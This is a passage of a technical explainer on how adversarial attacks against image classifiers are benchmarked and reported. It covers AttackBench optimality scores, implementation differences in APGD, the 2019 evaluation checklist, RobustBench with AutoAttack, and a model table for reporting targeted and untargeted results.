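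Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) audited the attacks themselves in *AttackBench*. *Evaluating the Evaluators* is a shorter account of the same work. Success rates suit attacks with a fixed budget, and median distances suit attacks that look for the smallest change, but neither is a fair test of both kinds. With a budget of 8/255, PGD may use all of it on an image where a change of 1/255 would have fooled the model, so the median size of its changes is not a useful measure of the smallest change that would cause an error.

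Cinà and colleagues convert every attack into a search for the smallest change that succeeds. For a fixed-budget attack under the L∞ norm, they start at 1/255 and double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, they repeatedly test the midpoint. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, six of the ten allowed runs remain, enough to locate the threshold to within about 0.06/255.

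All the runs for an image share a limit of 2,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. The software records the best point found, which prevents silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a point that isn't one.

Each attack then has a distance for every image, and therefore a full curve of accuracy against budget. The team compares this curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which has the shortest distance that any tested attack found for each image. If c is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, and A is the area under a curve up to ε₀, then

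optimality = (c · ε₀ − A for this attack) / (c · ε₀ − A for the best attack).

An attack scores 1 if it matches the best distance on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. The example below has five images, all classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Distances found | Optimality | Accuracy at budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 60% |
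| P | 1, 2, 2, 4, 8 | 78% | 80% |
| Q | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 67% | 60% |

Here ε₀ is 4, and each area is the average distance, with distances above 4 counted as 4. This gives 2.2 for the best attack and 2.6 for P, so P's optimality is (4 − 2.6)/(4 − 2.2), or 78%. P has the higher optimality, but Q is the better choice for testing a claim about a budget of 1.5. Optimality averages over all budgets, so a high score doesn't guarantee a strong attack at the budget being tested. It is also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so 100% means that no tested attack did better, though an untested one might.

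### What the comparison found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. They report 815 experiments, although their counts for the two datasets add up to 650. They used each implementation's default settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults rather than a poor method.

Only a few attacks consistently ranked near the top, including APGD and PDPGD, which both work under several norms. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several.

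Any wrong label counted as a success for every attack, including a version of APGD that targets several classes in turn. Under the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10, that version scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD scored 97.5%. On ImageNet, the scores were 99.2% and 97%. Targeting therefore helped little when both versions had the same limit on computation, although the gap at 8/255 could be larger than an average over all perturbation budgets suggests.

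Different implementations of the same attack varied much more. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of running it once. More restarts usually strengthen an attack, but total computation was fixed here, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

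The default loss may explain an even larger gap between two implementations of APGD. On ImageNet, the original reached 36.2% optimality under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while the AdvLib version reached 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy, and AdvLib used DLR. Cinà and colleagues found this difference by inspecting the code and don't report a test that changed the loss alone. The two implementations gave similar results on CIFAR-10, so the effect may depend on the networks. Still, a paper that reports only "APGD" doesn't specify the loss, which could change optimality by almost 60 points.

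With no limit on the size of the change, the Foolbox version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm. The attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, so it should succeed every time. The implementation or its starting points were probably faulty.

One of the CIFAR-10 networks came from a paper by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues had measured 90% accuracy on a network from the same paper, and APGD without a limit failed on all ten images they tested. In the later benchmark, the best APGD implementation reached 100% success without a limit, so the earlier failure probably came from the search rather than the network.

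### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who design or review defences. Five items bear directly on the match between the attack and the reported number:

- State the attacker's goal as part of the threat model.
- Change the loss as needed so that the attack causes misclassification of the complete defence.
- Try both targeted and untargeted attacks, and name the type used.
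- Plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to the point where the attack always succeeds.
- Take the most damaging attack for each image before averaging over images.

A precise goal makes a claim testable and limits what counts as a refutation. If a paper claims that its defence is robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful L∞ attack is useful research but doesn't refute that claim. Similarly, an untargeted attack doesn't refute a claim that covers only targeted attacks, though it does refute an unqualified claim of robust accuracy.

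Carlini and colleagues advise trying both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which were used. They list this advice among special cases, below the flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation. Stating the type seems to belong higher, since readers can't interpret an accuracy figure without it.

The curve provides several simple checks. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. The single-step targeted attack that Su and colleagues tested would fail this check. Also, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing.

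The rule for combining attacks is

accuracy = mean over images x of [min over attacks a of f(a(x))],

where f is 1 if the model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Carlini and colleagues observe that the result is often very close to that of the strongest single attack, but the rule prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

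The team warns that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. Some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy every item, and a useless defence could satisfy them all.

### A common metric on RobustBench

A public leaderboard can make most of these choices once for everyone. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaderboard that reports accuracy under AutoAttack. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the L2 budget is 0.5 on both CIFAR datasets. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves. They apply each of the four attacks only to images that the earlier ones failed to fool, so the reported accuracy reflects the worst case for each image across the four attacks.

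An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, averaged over attacks instead, which makes a model look more robust whenever someone adds a weak attack. If two attacks leave a model with 40% and 80% accuracy, the average is 60%. Adding a third that leaves 90% raises the average to 70%, while worst-case accuracy stays at or below 40%.

The leaderboard's headings also state the attack's goal. An early version of the site, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, labelled its main table with the dataset, norm and budget, the goal "Untargeted" and the attack "AutoAttack". It noted which models used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. For five models, it gave the accuracy from the original paper because that was lower than AutoAttack's. The largest difference was 0.06 percentage points, so AutoAttack was very close to the best known result on these conventional models.

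In May 2026, the leaderboard on the page where Croce and colleagues distribute the software listed a top accuracy of 73.71% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from a network with 93.68% clean accuracy. The most recent entries, including that network, date from 2024. In February 2026, a record of the code repository, Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, listed the last update as 11 months earlier, although the record was six months old. The leaderboard is still a useful reference, but it may be missing newer defences.

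Pintor and colleagues tested six published robust models. On each one, the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For the model by Carmon and colleagues, they measured accuracy under attack of 55% and 59% with two losses on 100 images, and the leaderboard lists 59.53%. For the model by Ding and colleagues, they measured 47% and 49%, and the leaderboard lists 41.44%. Failure without a limit is therefore a good reason to try another attack, but it doesn't show how far accuracy at the stated budget will fall.

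To keep a standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues generally accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation when classifying an image. These rules exclude many defences that mainly make attacks harder to run, but they could also exclude a good defence that breaks one of them.

The rules do not guarantee that AutoAttack will find the errors. AutoAttack left a k-Winners-Take-All model with 18.50% accuracy. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, had lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks finished, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now shows a warning when it detects signs that its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any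 evaluation has found.

A network trained with DUCAT, which uses dummy classes, appears to meet all three conditions, but AutoAttack's losses do not match the rule the defence uses to choose a label. The protocol also leaves out targeted success rates and accuracy at other budgets, which may matter more for a particular use.

### A table for reporting an evaluation

A short table can give readers what they need to interpret each number. In the invented example below, a ten-class model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and every attack has an L∞ budget of 8/255.

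| Evaluation | Goal | Loss | Choice of target | Success condition | Denominator | Budget | Aggregation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Any error | Margin | None | Wrong label | All 1,000 | L∞, 8/255 | Worst of 5 restarts per image | 52% accuracy |
| Every target | Any error | Target score minus correct score | Each of 9 wrong classes | Wrong label | All 1,000 | L∞, 8/255 | Worst of 9 runs per image | 50% accuracy |
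| Random target, target reached | Chosen class | Cross-entropy on target | One random wrong class per image | Target label | 900 initially correct | L∞, 8/255 | Any of 5 restarts | 20% success |
| Random target, any error | Chosen class | Cross-entropy on target | One random wrong class per image | Wrong label | All 1,000 | L∞, 8/255 | Worst of 5 restarts per image | 66% accuracy |
| All runs combined | Any error | All three | All of the above | Wrong label | All 1,000 | L∞, 8/255 | Worst of 19 runs per image | 49% accuracy |

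The fourth row has a goal mismatch, because the attack optimises for a chosen class but any wrong label counts as success. The 66% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the combined result of 49% is a much tighter one. A paper that reported only the 66% would overstate robust accuracy by at least 17 points.

The untargeted and every-target results can be compared directly as bounds because they share a success condition, denominator and perturbation budget. The two-point gap could come from targeting or from the extra runs, since the untargeted attack had five runs per image and the every-target attack had nine. Giving the untargeted attack nine runs would separate the two explanations.

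Readers can compare the 20% targeted success rate with the accuracies only after converting it. The attack reached its target on 180 of the 900 images the model initially classified correctly, so at most 720 of the 1,000 images are robust, which puts an upper bound of 72% on robust accuracy. The fourth row shows that another 60 images received some other wrong label, which lowers the bound to 66%.

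Comparisons with other papers depend on the same entries. Suppose another paper reports an untargeted success rate of 45% on initially correct images, with 80% clean accuracy and the same budget. Its accuracy under attack is 0.80 × 0.55, or 44%, provided that the images it initially misclassified stay misclassified. This figure is comparable with the 52% above, but both are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The second model may look worse only because it faced a stronger attack, so ranking the models requires running the same strong attacks on both.

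An accuracy measured under attack at one budget is also an upper bound on robust accuracy at any larger budget, but not at a smaller one. If a paper reports 60% accuracy at 4/255, that model's robust accuracy at 8/255 is also at most 60%, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. But a report of 52% at 8/255 gives no upper bound at 4/255. If another paper reports a median L2 distance, there is no simple way to convert it to any of these accuracies.

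Along with the table, readers need a full description of the attack, including the number of steps, the step size and the version of the code, since a default setting can change the result as much as the choice of attack. The released model should be the one that produced the published numbers, which was not the case for adversarial logit pairing.

### When to report a targeted attack

A targeted evaluation is appropriate when the harm depends on which wrong label the model gives, as in malware detection. Carlini and colleagues also mention a filter that labels explicit images as safe. In such cases, the target is the label that would cause the harm, and a random class would be a poor substitute.

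With only two labels, the attack's objective may not need to change, because any error on a malicious file labels it harmless and the targeted and untargeted goals are the same. The reported rate should be calculated over malicious files only. Pintor and colleagues repeated one such test on 100 Windows malware samples that a detector had initially flagged. After the attack, the detector still flagged 26% of them. For 12% of the samples, the attack had found a version that evaded detection but returned one that did not, a failure called silent success. Returning the best version found could have lowered detection to about 14%.

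With more labels, the numbers to report depend on how much choice the attacker has:

- If one particular label is harmful, the paper should give the success rate for that label, separately for each relevant true class.
- If several labels are harmful, it should attack each of them and count an image as a success if any attack reaches its own target. An average over the targets would understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the easiest.
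- If the attacker must produce an arbitrary assigned label, the success rate over random targets is the right figure. The success rate for the least likely class can be added as a harder case.

For each of these, the paper should state how often the model gives the harmful label without an attack, and whether the denominator excludes those inputs. It should also give the success rate at several budgets or the median distance to the target. If the paper also makes a broader claim about robust accuracy, it needs a separate attack that counts any error as a success.
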